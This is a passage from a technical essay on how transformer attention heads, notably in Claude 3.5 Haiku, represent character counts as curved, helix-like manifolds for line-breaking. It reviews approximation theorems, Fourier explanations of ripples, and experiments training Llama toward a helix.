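$$a_1(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-t_1)/\tau}}, \qquad a_2(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-t_2)/\tau}},$$

where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the points at which the two heads are halfway, and $\tau$ sets the width of both ramps. Eliminating $t$ gives

$$a_2 = \frac{a_1}{a_1 + e^{k}(1-a_1)}, \qquad k = \frac{t_2 - t_1}{\tau}.$$

If the write directions are perpendicular and have length one, this is the equation of the path in the plane. The path's shape depends only on $k$, the delay between the heads relative to the width of their ramps. Its greatest distance from the diagonal is $\tanh(k/4)/\sqrt2$, which is 0 for $k=0$, 0.17 for $k=1$, 0.33 for $k=2$ and 0.54 for $k=4$. A response takes about $4.4\,\tau$ to go from 10 to 90 percent, so at $k=4$ the delay is nearly as long as the ramp. For very long delays, the path approaches a right-angle corner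 that is 0.71 from the diagonal.

Even without a delay, the path curves if the two heads reach their halfway points at the same $t$ but rise at different speeds. The curve is then S-shaped and crosses the diagonal.

What would give different heads different delays? A toy head with one kind of positional encoding shows that a single number can be enough. In ALiBi, as O'Desky describes it, a head subtracts a penalty $\mu$ from a token's score for each step of distance. Let all tokens since the newline have the same source and the same score apart from this penalty, let the newline have an extra score $c$, and ignore everything before it. After $t$ tokens, the newline's score is $c - \mu t$, and adding up the other tokens' exponentials gives the share of attention that has left the newline:

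$$a(t) = \frac{1 - e^{-\mu t}}{1 - e^{-\mu t} + e^{c-\mu t}(1-e^{-\mu})} .$$

This share reaches one half at $t = \tfrac1\mu \ln\!\big(1 + e^{c}(1-e^{-\mu})\big)$. With $\mu = 1$, extra scores of 3, 7 and 11 put the halfway points at 2.6, 6.5 and 10.5 tokens. Three heads that differ only in their write directions and in how strongly they favour the newline would thus produce a smooth version of the path along the cube. Gurnee and colleagues found heads with staggered offsets in Haiku's first layer, but this doesn't show that Haiku sets the offsets this way.

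Responses can also rise and fall. The half circle $\cos\theta\,u + \sin\theta\,w$ is a sum of two one-dimensional outputs with responses $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, and neither is an affine function of the other. Haiku's boundary heads, which attend to the previous newline when the current line is nearly full, behave similarly. Gurnee and colleagues plotted three of them, each with a response that peaks at a different number of remaining characters. One head's response rises and falls between 5 and 17 remaining characters, so its outputs at those two counts are similar, but the sum of the three heads' outputs is different. In the plot, each head's output is almost one-dimensional and the sum is a two-dimensional curve. The plot shows only the two leading principal components, which hold 92 percent of the variance, so the curve could also have a smaller bend into a third dimension.

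### Heads as hidden units

The sum of staggered heads has the same form as a neural network with one hidden layer and a single input $t$:

$$x(t) = b + \sum_h u_h\; \varphi(w_h t + c_h).$$

Here $\varphi$ is the activation function, $w_h$ and $c_h$ set the slope and threshold of hidden unit $h$, and $u_h$ contains the weights from that unit to the outputs. A head's response function corresponds to the unit's activation, its delay to the threshold, and its write direction to the outgoing weights. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) draws the same comparison for attention layers whose heads stay the same size as more are added.

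A head behaves much like a sigmoid unit (one with an S-shaped activation) when two tokens share nearly all of its attention. A lemma in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* bounds the error from ignoring the other tokens. With $n$ tokens, the two leading weights are within $\epsilon$ of the two-source formula if the third-highest score is at least $\ln(n-2) - \ln\epsilon$ below the highest. For 100 tokens and an error of 0.01, the condition requires a gap of about 9.2, so the third token gets at most about a ten-thousandth of the top token's weight. A head that spreads its attention over several tokens doesn't meet this condition, and can behave like a sigmoid unit only if those tokens have nearly the same source or average out to a single source.

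Unlike a hidden unit, whose outgoing weights can take any value, a head can't move its output further than the distance between its sources after the OV map. An attention weight also can't exceed 1, whereas a ReLU unit's output keeps growing as its input grows.

Saturating ramps are nonetheless enough to trace any curve approximately. Choose points $t_0 < t_1 < \dots < t_H$ along the range of the variable, and let $r_h$ be a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 between $t_{h-1}$ and $t_h$. To follow a given curve $\mu(t)$, let head $h$ write the step between two neighbouring points on it:

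$$x(t) = \mu(t_0) + \sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(t)\,\big(\mu(t_h) - \mu(t_{h-1})\big).$$

At $t_h$, the first $h$ ramps have reached 1 and the others are still at 0, so the steps add up to $\mu(t_h) - \mu(t_0)$ and the path meets the curve exactly. Between the chosen points, the path is straight. $H$ heads can therefore trace any path made of $H$ straight segments, and enough heads can come as close as desired to any continuous curve over a finite range.

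A half circle shows how many heads this takes. With $H$ equal segments, one per head, the largest gap between the segments and the arc is $1 - \cos(\pi/2H)$ of the radius. This is 13 percent for three heads, 5 percent for five and about 1 percent for ten. Adding heads here makes the curve more accurate without adding dimensions, because all the heads write in the same plane. Three or more heads therefore can't have linearly independent directions.

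### What approximation theorems say about several heads

An ordinary network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2024) cites this classical result before turning to attention. The theorems for attention make different assumptions, and some concern precision or which tokens to attend to, not the shape of the output.

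*Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* extends its single-head result to one layer with $H$ heads. The target at each token is again a ramp between two limits, $a$ and $b$. The construction now shares out the interpolation points, of which there are more than the $n$ tokens, and gives each head $n-2$ of them. Each head also has two extra positions that output zero, which it uses when the target value falls outside its own part of the interval. The error is at most

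$$\frac{b-a}{(n-2)H}$$

plus a term that vanishes as one scales up the attention scores. For a count from 0 to 150, five heads and 52 tokens, the first part is 0.6 characters.

In this construction, all the heads write to the same output coordinate. Their sum approximates a single number and stays on a straight line, so extra heads improve precision without adding curvature. Each head returns to zero outside its own interval, whereas the staggered ramps in the cube example stay at 1 once they have risen. The theorem also assumes that a linear map has already written the interpolation points into the tokens, which ordinary text doesn't provide.

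The same work trains one-layer models on 1,000 synthetic samples and reports that the mean squared error falls as $1/H$, in agreement with the theorem. But the theorem bounds the absolute error, and if that falls as $1/H$, the squared error should fall as $1/H^2$. The experiment therefore supports the downward trend more than the exact rate.

Its more general theorem covers the approximation of every continuous function from sequences to sequences on a closed and bounded domain, with the error averaged over the domain. (A variant bounds the largest error.) The construction uses either two layers of multi-head attention with suitable linear maps before each, or one layer followed by another softmax. The proof places a grid over all possible inputs and uses the first layer to detect the nearest grid point. The number of heads grows with the number of grid points, which is $10^{dn}$ for $n$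 tokens of $d$ dimensions with ten grid values per coordinate. The theorem therefore establishes that attention can approximate such functions without an MLP, but it establishes little about what a layer with a few dozen heads can do.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues describe another restriction on small heads, the low-rank bottleneck, which limits the attention patterns a single head can produce on a given input. In their first theorem, they prove that if the head's query and key dimension is at least the number of tokens $n$, and the token vectors are linearly independent, the head can produce any pattern of strictly positive weights with a suitable choice of query and key matrices. If the dimension is smaller than $n$, there are inputs and patterns for which no choice works. For example, take a one-dimensional head and two tokens with values 1 and 0. The second token's query is zero whatever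 the query matrix, so both of its scores are zero and the head has to split that token's attention evenly.

The guarantee applies to one fixed input, with matrices tailored to it, so a large head may not be able to produce every desired pattern on every text. Despite the negative half of the result, a small head may still produce useful patterns. Amsel and colleagues cite a later result that a rank of about $\log n$ is enough for any sparse pattern, in which each token attends to only a few others.

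A second theorem by Bhojanapalli and colleagues compares two kinds of multi-head layer. In the usual kind, the head size is the model's width $d$ divided by the number of heads, so adding heads shrinks each one. In the other, every head has a fixed size $d_p$. With more than $d/d_p$ heads and inputs of at least two tokens, the fixed-size layers can compute functions that the usual ones can't reproduce exactly. The proof uses layers in which all heads share the same query-key matrix, of rank $d_p$, and the combined value and output matrix has full rank. It shows that the two kinds of layer give different outputs for some input, but not how large the difference is.

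Their experiments suggest that shrinking the heads slightly hurts performance in practice. In BERT-Large, a 24-layer language model, going from 8 to 32 heads at a constant 336 million parameters lowered the F1 score on a question-answering test from 90.9 to 90.5. With a fixed head size and a smaller width, the same change raised the score from 89.6 to 91.0, but the model also grew from 168 to 319 million parameters.

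Amsel and colleagues prove that, for some tasks, adding more small heads can't efficiently make up for their size. Their target function receives several points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions and returns the one nearest to a query point. A single head that compares all $d$ dimensions can approximate this function to any accuracy, for any number of points. Suppose instead that each head chooses its attention weights by any rule, but only from a projection of the points to $r$ dimensions. Even with just two points, perpendicular to each other and otherwise random, a relative squared error below $\epsilon$ then requires roughly $(d/r)^{1/\epsilon}$ heads or more. For very small errors, the required number grows exponentially with $d$ if $r$ stays fixed.

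For a variant of the task, with a constant added to each distance, they prove an exponential bound that holds even when $r$ is 99 percent of $d$. This bound also assumes a limit on the size of the value matrices, since very large ones could take the place of very many heads.

Their experiments, which trained transformers to find the farthest of 16 points in 64 dimensions, are consistent with this. One-layer transformers failed even with 128 heads of rank 32, but succeeded with heads of rank 64. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) reports a similar result for regression from examples in the prompt. Transformers of various sizes could learn this task only when the head dimension was nearly as large as the input dimension.

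In the lower bounds of Amsel and colleagues, the rank $r$ limits what a head can compare when computing where to attend. The heads fail because the correct attention target depends on every dimension of the input, not because they have too few write directions. The matrices that determine what they write may have full rank. A count curve requires much less of the QK circuit. In the ALiBi example, each head needs only one query-key dimension, to give the newline its extra score. So these bounds don't rule out a few small heads tracing a count curve, and they don't establish how many heads such a curve needs.

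Amsel and colleagues also show how a second layer can help. For two points, they use on the order of $d^3/\epsilon^2$ rank-one heads, each of which picks the right point slightly more often than chance, and a second layer that takes a majority vote. The second layer receives only the sum of the heads' outputs, which doesn't show how many heads chose each point, so they attach two extra coordinates to each point as a label. The votes then add up separately from the points. Similarly, when the heads that form a count curve write in independent directions, a later layer can recover each head's response from the sum with a linear map, but if they share one direction, it can recover only their total.

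## Why represent one number on a curve instead of a line?

Staggered heads could place the counts evenly along a straight line if they all wrote in the same direction. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a curve is more useful to the model because it keeps the counts further apart and makes them easier to compare. Other researchers derive similar curves from the statistics of text, without assuming that the model needs them for a computation.

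### Keeping 150 counts apart

Suppose the counts from 1 to 150 lie on a ray from the origin, with a gap of $\delta$ between neighbours. The vectors are noisy, so $\delta$ has to exceed the noise for later layers to distinguish 41 from 42. But the vector for 150 is 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Shrinking $\delta$ keeps the vectors short but makes neighbouring counts harder to distinguish.

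Normalisation makes this worse because it rescales every vector to about the same length and leaves only its direction. A ray from the origin would collapse to a single point. A line that misses the origin keeps its points distinct, but however long it is, it spans an angle of at most 180 degrees as seen from the origin, so the 149 gaps average at most 1.2 degrees each.

On a curve through several dimensions, the vectors can have similar lengths and still be far apart. For example, the curve can go once around in the first of three perpendicular planes, twice around in the second and three times around in the third, with the same radius in each. All 150 vectors then have the same length, and neighbours are 5.2 degrees apart, more than four times as far as on the line.

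A curve that winds too much also causes errors. If it makes one turn in one plane and ten in another, counts 15 apart have a cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between their vectors) of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for adjacent counts. Moderate noise could then shift a count by 15 characters.

The curve may reduce confusion between neighbouring character counts, but some confusion remains in Haiku after layer 1, where classification probes have a root mean squared error of 5 characters.

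### Comparing two counts

To predict a line break, a model has to compare the current count $c$ with the line width $w$. An attention head makes such comparisons with a dot product. On a circle this works well. Place each count at an angle of $\omega c$ and each width at $\omega w$, and let the QK circuit rotate the counts by $\omega\epsilon$. The dot product is then

$$\cos\big(\omega\,(c + \epsilon - w)\big),$$

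which is largest when the count is $\epsilon$ characters short of the width. Haiku's boundary heads use a rotation of this kind.

Comparing counts on a single circle gives only a broad peak, and adding dimensions makes it sharper. If 300 characters make a full turn, a count that is 20 characters off still scores 0.91 of the maximum. Adding a plane in which the curve turns twice as fast and another in which it turns three times as fast, with all three planes weighted equally, lowers this to 0.63.

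Gurnee and colleagues argue that a linear map can only scale and shift numbers represented on a line, so comparing the two numbers amounts to multiplying them. The product keeps rising with the count and has no natural threshold.

This overstates the limitation. If the line misses the origin, the vectors have the form $a + cu$ for counts and $b + wv$ for widths, and the constant parts $a$ and $b$ are available to the QK circuit as well. If $a$ and $u$ are linearly independent, and $b$ and $v$ are too, there is a QK matrix that gives the score

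$$\kappa\,(c + \epsilon - w)$$

for any constant $\kappa$. Suppose the only other token competing for attention has a score of zero. The newline then gets half the attention exactly when $c = w - \epsilon$, and more after that. So a head can detect the approaching end of a line, for any line width, from two straight representations.

An attention head can't use a count represented on a straight line to respond most strongly at one particular distance from the end. For a fixed width, its score is a linear function of the count, so it can't rise and then fall. A curve makes this peaked response possible. Sliding along the representation doesn't by itself require a curve, since a linear map that sends $a$ to $a + u$ and leaves $u$ unchanged moves every point on the line one count further along.

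Gurnee and colleagues note that no linear map slides a generic, strongly curved path along itself. Such a map exists for a circle and for a path that goes around several planes at different whole-number speeds.

Modell and colleagues give a more general reason for using a curve. If a number $z$ is represented on a line, a linear map can recover only $z$, rescaled and shifted. If the vector also has coordinates proportional to $z^2$, $z^3$ and so on up to $z^p$, a linear map can recover any polynomial in $z$ of degree up to $p$. This takes $p+2$ dimensions, including one for a constant, one for $z$ and one that keeps the vector's length at one. Their working assumption, which they present as plausible but unproven, is that networks arrange their vectors so that linear maps can compute as much as possible.

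### Where the ripples come from

As two counts in Haiku move further apart, the similarity between their representations drops below zero, becomes positive again and then fades. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing. They find it in the average vectors, the probes and the sparse features, and explain it with an idealised example.

Place $n$ points around a circle and suppose we want a unit vector for each, similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to the vectors of points further away. The desired similarity depends only on the distance $d$ between two points, so the table of similarities is

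$$X_{jk} = f(j-k),$$

where $f$ has a narrow peak at zero, is symmetric and wraps around the circle. Each row of $X$ is the row above it shifted by one place. Such a matrix is called circulant.

The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are waves. To see this, multiply $X$ by the vector with entries $\cos(2\pi mk/n)$ and substitute $d = j-k$:

$$\sum_k f(j-k)\cos\frac{2\pi mk}{n} = \cos\frac{2\pi mj}{n}\;\sum_d f(d)\cos\frac{2\pi md}{n}.$$

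A second term, with sines, drops out because $f$ is symmetric. The result is the same wave multiplied by a number $\hat f(m) = \sum_d f(d)\cos(2\pi md/n)$, the Fourier coefficient of $f$ at frequency $m$. The sine wave of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue. For odd $n$, adding up all the waves gives back the original similarity:

$$f(d) = \frac1n\Big[\hat f(0) + 2\sum_{m=1}^{(n-1)/2}\hat f(m)\cos\frac{2\pi md}{n}\Big].$$

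The exact vectors need up to $n$ dimensions. To fit them into five, one keeps the eigenvectors with the five largest eigenvalues, which gives the smallest total squared error in the similarities. If the coefficients are positive and shrink with frequency, these are the constant, the two waves of frequency 1 and the two of frequency 2. Writing $x$ for $2\pi d/n$, the similarity that remains is

$$f_5(d) = \frac1n\big[\hat f(0) + 2\hat f(1)\cos x + 2\hat f(2)\cos 2x\big].$$

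For a very narrow peak the three coefficients are nearly equal. On a circle of 150 points, the similarity relative to its peak is then as follows:

| Distance between points | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative similarity | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.00 | −0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The original $f$ is zero at large distances only because many waves cancel there. Without the high frequencies, the low-frequency waves no longer cancel, and they leave a negative band followed by a positive one. A wider peak has smaller high-frequency coefficients, so removing them changes it less. If the coefficients are in the ratio 1 to 0.9 to 0.66, for example, the bands shrink to −0.15 and 0.13.

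The same calculation gives the shape of the curve. In five dimensions, each point has one constant coordinate, two that go around a circle once, and two that go around another circle twice. Plotting the first pair with only one coordinate from the second pair shows a ring that ripples up and down. Rotating the first pair's plane by $2\pi/n$ and the second pair's by twice that angle moves every point to the next, so the five-dimensional curve can slide along itself.

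Gurnee and colleagues also produce ripples without Fourier analysis. They simulate 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side and repels all the others. The points settle into a rippled curve with two rings in its similarity matrix. A narrower zone of attraction, or more dimensions, makes the curve bend more. In three dimensions, the curve looks like the seam of a baseball.

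The printed force formula doesn't quite match this description, because it turns repulsive from the fourth neighbour on. The simulation illustrates that packing many ordered points into a few dimensions can produce ripples. But its forces directly impose what the resolution argument assumes, so it can't show that training a language model creates the same pressure. The resulting curves generally can't slide along themselves either.

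For Haiku's actual curve, Fourier components explain at most 10 percent less variance than the same number of principal components. This is a good fit, because principal components explain the most variance possible for their number. Part of the gap arises because Haiku represents larger counts more coarsely than smaller ones, while the Fourier construction treats all counts alike. However, slow waves fit many smooth curves well, and a separate objection is that PCA can itself make data look curved.

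### Curves that follow from the data

In the derivation above, someone chose the similarity matrix because it seemed useful. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from a matrix measured in text. They study word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from how often words occur near each other. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together and $P_i$ is that of word $i$ alone, these models approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of

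$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)},$$

which measures how much more often two words occur together than by chance.

For the months of the year, $M_{ij}$ depends mostly on how many months lie between months $i$ and $j$, so $M$ is nearly circulant and the embeddings have to follow waves, as in the derivation of ringing. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) reports that the average of $M_{ij}$ at each separation explains 87 percent of the variation in $M$ between months in a 17-million-word Wikipedia corpus. The predicted month vectors have a mean cosine similarity of 0.96 with the learned ones, compared with 0.35 when the labels are shuffled.

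Years and character counts don't wrap around. For such open ranges, Karkada and colleagues assume that co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, as $e^{-|\Delta x|/\sigma}$, and solve for the eigenvectors exactly. The coordinates are again sines and cosines, but they no longer complete a whole number of turns. A wave of frequency $k$ has an amplitude of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k^2}},$$

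so the slow waves dominate. Two components show an open arc, and the third adds a ripple. The curves they predict for years closely match both word embeddings and the internal vectors of a language model.

They also removed every co-occurrence of one month with another from the Wikipedia statistics. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle, in the right order. They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski", for example, occurs more often near "December" than near "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months.

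These results weaken the idea that a curve must exist because the network computes with it. A word embedding model doesn't add months or compare dates, yet it learns the circle. Storan and colleagues point out that networks trained on modular addition also learn Fourier features, but in that case the symmetry comes from the task. So we can't tell from a circle alone whether it came from the data or from the computation.

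Modell and colleagues prove that lengths along the curve are proportional to lengths in the concept, assuming that cosine similarity between nearby values decreases with their distance in the concept. For years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, distances based on evenly spaced years did not match the curve. Distances on the scale $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, where 2019 is the year GPT-2 came out, matched with a correlation of 0.99. Recent years are therefore further apart than early ones, which is hard to explain with statistics that depend only on the interval between two years. Modell and colleagues chose this scale after even spacing had failed, so it needs confirmation on other models.

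It is less clear how this applies to character counts. Month names appear in text, but a token's position in the line is not written there, so there are no co-occurrences of "count 41" and "count 42" to measure. The model has to compute the count from context. Karkada and colleagues prove their results only for word embeddings and leave quantities that depend on context as an open problem.

### What would tell the accounts apart

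Both accounts predict waves, ripples, an approximate way to slide the curve, and fewer dimensions for a shorter range. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the flatter curve for characters remaining to its smaller range, which is fewer than 40 values. But if similarity fades over a fixed number of characters, a shorter range takes fewer waves to represent, whatever the model uses them for.

Testing these explanations would require changing the training data or the network. For example, researchers could train one model on text with only 80-character lines and another on text with many different line widths. The first model wouldn't need to compare its character count with a width computed from earlier lines, so the comparison argument predicts that its curve would be simpler. A statistical explanation would have to predict the curve's shape for each corpus in advance, using only measurements of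 the text.

A more direct test is to force the count onto a line during training, in every dimension that carries information about it, and see whether the model gets worse at predicting line breaks. If it didn't, the curve would look like a by-product.

### Training a model towards a helix

Todd, Haklay and colleagues come closest to such an experiment in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026). They trained Llama-3.1-8B to have a cleaner count curve and checked whether it then broke lines more accurately. They froze the original weights and trained only low-rank adapters, which are small additions to those weights, in layers 0 to 5.

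They first fitted three linear probes to the vectors after layer 5, one for the count and two for a sine and a cosine that complete a turn every 155 characters. For a count $v$, the target was a point on a helix,

$$\big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi v}{155},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi v}{155},\; \tfrac{v}{155}\big),$$

after rotating and scaling the helix to fit the model's own averages. One part of the training loss pulled the average for each count towards its target. The other pushed the scatter around each average towards half its original size. Nothing in the loss rewarded correct predictions. For comparison, they trained an adapter of the same size in the usual way, on predicting the next token.

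Training used lines of up to 150 characters and testing used lines of up to 300. The error is the number of characters by which the model's first predicted line break misses the correct width. To isolate the effect of the helix, Todd and colleagues also tried several other targets:

| Training target | Dimensions supervised | Mean error in characters |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 13.5 |
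| Next-token prediction | – | 4.6 |
| Ideal helix | 3 | 7.3 |
| Exact count for each token | 1 | 7.9 |
| Circle only | 2 | 8.2 |
| Evenly spaced line | 1 | 8.4 |
| Model's own averages, in the helix coordinates | 3 | 9.0 |
| Model's own averages, in the top three principal components | 3 | 9.6 |
| Ideal helix in three random dimensions | 3 | 10.6 |
| Ideal helix in the top three principal components | 3 | 13.2 |

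The helix reduced the error by 6.2 characters, more than any other geometric target. Most of that reduction didn't require a curved target, since the evenly spaced line achieved 82 percent of it and training a single probe to output the exact count achieved 90 percent.

The remaining gap of 1.1 characters between the line and the helix is hard to attribute to curvature. The helix constrained three dimensions and the line only one. The line also used the settings that Todd and colleagues had selected for the helix, and a change in settings can affect the error by more than this gap. Enlarging one of the other targets, the model's own averages in principal components, lowered its error from 9.6 to 7.8 characters. Two curved targets, the model's own averages in either set of coordinates, also did worse than the line.

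The line target also doesn't guarantee a straight representation. It fixes the count's position along one direction and leaves all the others free, so Llama's existing curve can remain in those other directions and later layers can keep using it. The experiment therefore compares two ways of improving a curved representation and doesn't test a model that has only a line.

The interventions raise further doubts about whether the helix caused the improvement. Todd and colleagues copied the three helix coordinates from the trained model into the original one, and the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. They had to copy 1,024 of the 4,096 dimensions at layer 5 to recover 68 percent of the improvement. Deleting the top three principal components of the count averages from the original model raised its error at width 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Deleting the helix coordinates had little effect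 at widths up to 150 and a larger effect on longer lines. Within the training range, the model seems to depend mainly on count information outside the coordinates that the training shaped.

The adapter trained on next-token prediction reached the lowest error of all, yet its vectors were barely more helical than the original model's. An ideal helix explained 73 percent of their variance, compared with 69 percent in the original model and 93 percent after helix training. Helix training also lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 65.4 to 62.5 percent, while next-token training lowered it only to 64.9.

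Curved targets had a larger lead on a second task. On questions such as which month comes four months after June, the original model answered 36 percent correctly. Training towards circles raised this to 73 percent, and training towards evenly spaced lines raised it to 61 percent. But the circles constrained 14 dimensions and the lines only two. Training towards just two points on a line, one for odd numbers and one for even, reached 63 percent. Llama solves these questions with periodic features tied to decimal digits, so circles may help here for reasons that don't apply to counting characters.

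The paper is good evidence that a more accurate count representation improves line breaking, but not that the representation has to be curved. A fairer comparison would match the number of supervised dimensions, tune each target separately and remove the count from every direction outside the target.

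## How do first-layer heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku count characters?

Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to count characters from ordinary text, some of which has line breaks at a fixed width, and nobody trained it to represent the count as a helix. Gurnee and colleagues traced the count to a few attention heads in the first layer, which they call layer 0, and to the embeddings those heads take as input.

### The line-breaking task

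Source code, email archives, scanned articles and court rulings often have a maximum line width. To predict such text well, a model has to predict a newline wherever the next word wouldn't fit. But it receives only a list of token numbers, without any layout, and the text doesn't state the width.

Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the task with a prompt that has a line width of 50 characters. Its last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", is 42 characters long. Adding a space and the next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51 characters, so the correct prediction is a newline. In a second version, the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46 characters.

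The model has to infer the width from earlier lines. The width is at least the length of a finished line, and less than the length that line would have had with the next word added. The first line of the example has 49 characters and the next word is "the", so this line shows only that the width is between 49 and 52. At a width of 51, "aluminum" would fit. So a model can count perfectly and still break a line in the wrong place, either because it inferred the wrong width or because it expected a different next word.

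Gurnee and colleagues built a dataset by removing all newlines from a collection of prose and inserting new ones so that each line ended at the last word boundary within $k$ characters, for $k = 15, 20, \dots, 150$. They tested Haiku on 200 passages with widths from 20 to 140. By the third line, it predicted newlines in the right places with high probability.

The character count at a token is the number of characters since the last newline, including those in the token itself. In this dataset, a count of 10 occurs at all 28 widths, but a count of 120 occurs only at the seven largest.

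Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat these measurements. Haiku's weights have never been public, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the model's retirement date as 19 February 2026.

### The count curve

Gurnee and colleagues first tried linear regression probes and made little progress, partly because they hadn't yet separated the character count from the line width. But a linear probe for the character count predicts it well after layer 1, with an $R^2$ of 0.985. If every line width contributes the same amount of text, the counts have a standard deviation of about 33 characters, so the probe's typical error is about four characters.

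The first sign of a curve came from sparse features. Gurnee and colleagues used a ten-million-feature crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but describes several layers at once. On the word "called" in the aluminum prompt, they noticed two active features that seemed to respond to counts of 35–55 and 45–65. The count there is 42, so the second range can only be approximate. They then averaged every feature's activity at each count and found ten that varied smoothly and strongly with the count.

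For most character counts, two of the ten features are active, one weakening as the next strengthens. Each feature covers a wider range of counts as the count increases, so the features distinguish large counts less finely than small ones. A count represented along a straight line wouldn't need ten directions, and this pattern led Gurnee and colleagues to look for a curve.

The layer-2 averages for the 150 character counts form a curve, and six principal components capture 95 percent of their variance. The curve looks like a helix in the first three components and twists in a more complicated way in the other three. Rebuilding the averages from the ten features alone gives vectors that stay close to the curve, with slight kinks near the features' own directions.

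Crosscoders of different sizes produced features with very similar ranges. Some features depend on line width as well as character count. Of three that respond to counts of roughly 20 to 45, one is active at all widths, another responds more strongly in long lines, and the third responds more strongly when the count is close to the end of the line. The vector for a given count therefore differs somewhat between narrow and wide text, which the curve of averages doesn't show.

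### Counting with a single head

The toy counter described earlier needs only one head. Each token since the newline takes a fixed share $\alpha$ of the head's attention, so the counter works for lines of up to $1/\alpha$ tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues put the average token at about 4.5 characters, so a line of 150 characters has about 33 tokens. If each token takes a 0.03 share of the attention from the newline, there is just enough for all 33. But if the tokens average only three characters, the line has 50 tokens, and the newline's attention runs out before the last 17. A smaller share would cover all 50 tokens, but each token would then move the output less, making neighbouring counts harder to tell apart.

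Softmax causes a further difficulty. Let every token since the newline have a score of 0, let the newline have a score of $c$, and ignore everything earlier. After $t$ tokens, each token's weight is

$$\frac{1}{e^{c}+t},$$

which shrinks as the line grows. To keep it fixed at $\alpha$, the newline's score would have to change with $t$:

$$c(t) = \ln\!\Big(\frac1\alpha - t\Big).$$

With $\alpha = 0.02$, the score starts at 3.9, is still 3.2 after 25 tokens and drops to 0 after 49. At 50 tokens, no score works. The head therefore needs some signal of how far away the newline is to count in equal steps.

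If the score stays fixed instead, the share of attention that has left the newline is $t/(e^c+t)$, which keeps growing with $t$, but more and more slowly. With $e^c = 50$, the first ten tokens reduce the newline's share by 17 percentage points, while tokens 41 to 50 reduce it by less than 6.

Theoretical constructions for counting have the same problem, because attention weights sum to one and so produce fractions instead of totals. In *Counting Like Transformers* (2024), a head with uniform attention computes $C(i)/(i+1)$ at position $i$, where $C(i)$ is the number of tokens so far that have some property. The construction also stores $1/(i+1)$ at every position for later comparisons.

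*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) describes a head that attends only to copies of the current token. If there are $n$ copies, each gets a weight of about $1/n$, and an MLP then has to turn $1/n$ into $n$. How much the MLP has to compute depends on the method. *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) finds that a small MLP is enough when attention compares the tokens directly, because attention then does most of the computation.

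The first-layer heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku count characters using the fraction of attention each one places on the newline. That fraction starts to fall at different points in the line for different heads, so at most points at least one head's fraction is changing quickly.

### Token lengths in the embeddings

Counting characters instead of tokens requires the length of each token. Layer-0 heads read the embeddings directly, so the embeddings must already encode these lengths.

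Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's embeddings over all tokens of the same length, for lengths of 1 to 14 characters. Three principal components capture 70 percent of the variance between these averages. The averages lie roughly on a circle in the first two components and oscillate in the third, much like the rippled curves found for character counts. The crosscoder also has layer-0 features for short, medium and long words. These features overlap, and on some common tokens none of them is active. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that in those cases a feature for the specific token also carries its length.

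Open models also store token length in their embeddings. In *Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models on Surface Information of Tokens*, Hiraoka and Okazaki (2024) trained small three-layer networks to predict a token's length from its embedding and tested them on tokens left out of training. The mean squared error was 0.35 for LLaMA2-7B, or a typical error of about 0.6 characters, and 9.48 for Word2Vec, an older word embedding model, or about three characters. The two models have different vocabularies and training data, so the comparison is only rough.

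A three-layer network can extract information that a linear map can't, though, and a head's OV circuit is linear. The LLaMA result therefore shows that the embeddings contain token length, but not that an attention head could use it.

*How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) points out that short words tend to be frequent function words and long words tend to be rarer content words. Averaging embeddings by length therefore also sorts them partly by frequency and meaning, which may explain some of the circular pattern. A head that used frequency as a stand-in for length would still count fairly well on ordinary prose, but it would underestimate lines with many long but common words.

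### One newline, several offsets

A head's usual attention sink is the first token in the text. *How Attention Sinks Emerge in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to causal masking rather than to any special meaning of a start marker. Under causal masking, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Over the first two layers, the network builds a fixed vector of unusual length at position zero, which gives later heads a constant reference point.

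The newline sink in Haiku is different because it moves with every line. It also works in layer 0, before the network has computed anything at that position, so the heads have to recognise the newline from its embedding. Counting depends on how far back the newline is.

Gurnee and colleagues describe each counting head $h$ with two numbers, $s_h$ and $r_h$. For the first $s_h$ tokens after a newline, the head attends almost only to the newline. It then begins to spread its attention over the most recent tokens, up to $r_h$ of them. Once the line has about $s_h + r_h$ tokens, the newline gets almost no attention. The heads have different values of $s_h$, so they shift attention away from the newline at different points in the line, which lets the sum of their outputs curve.

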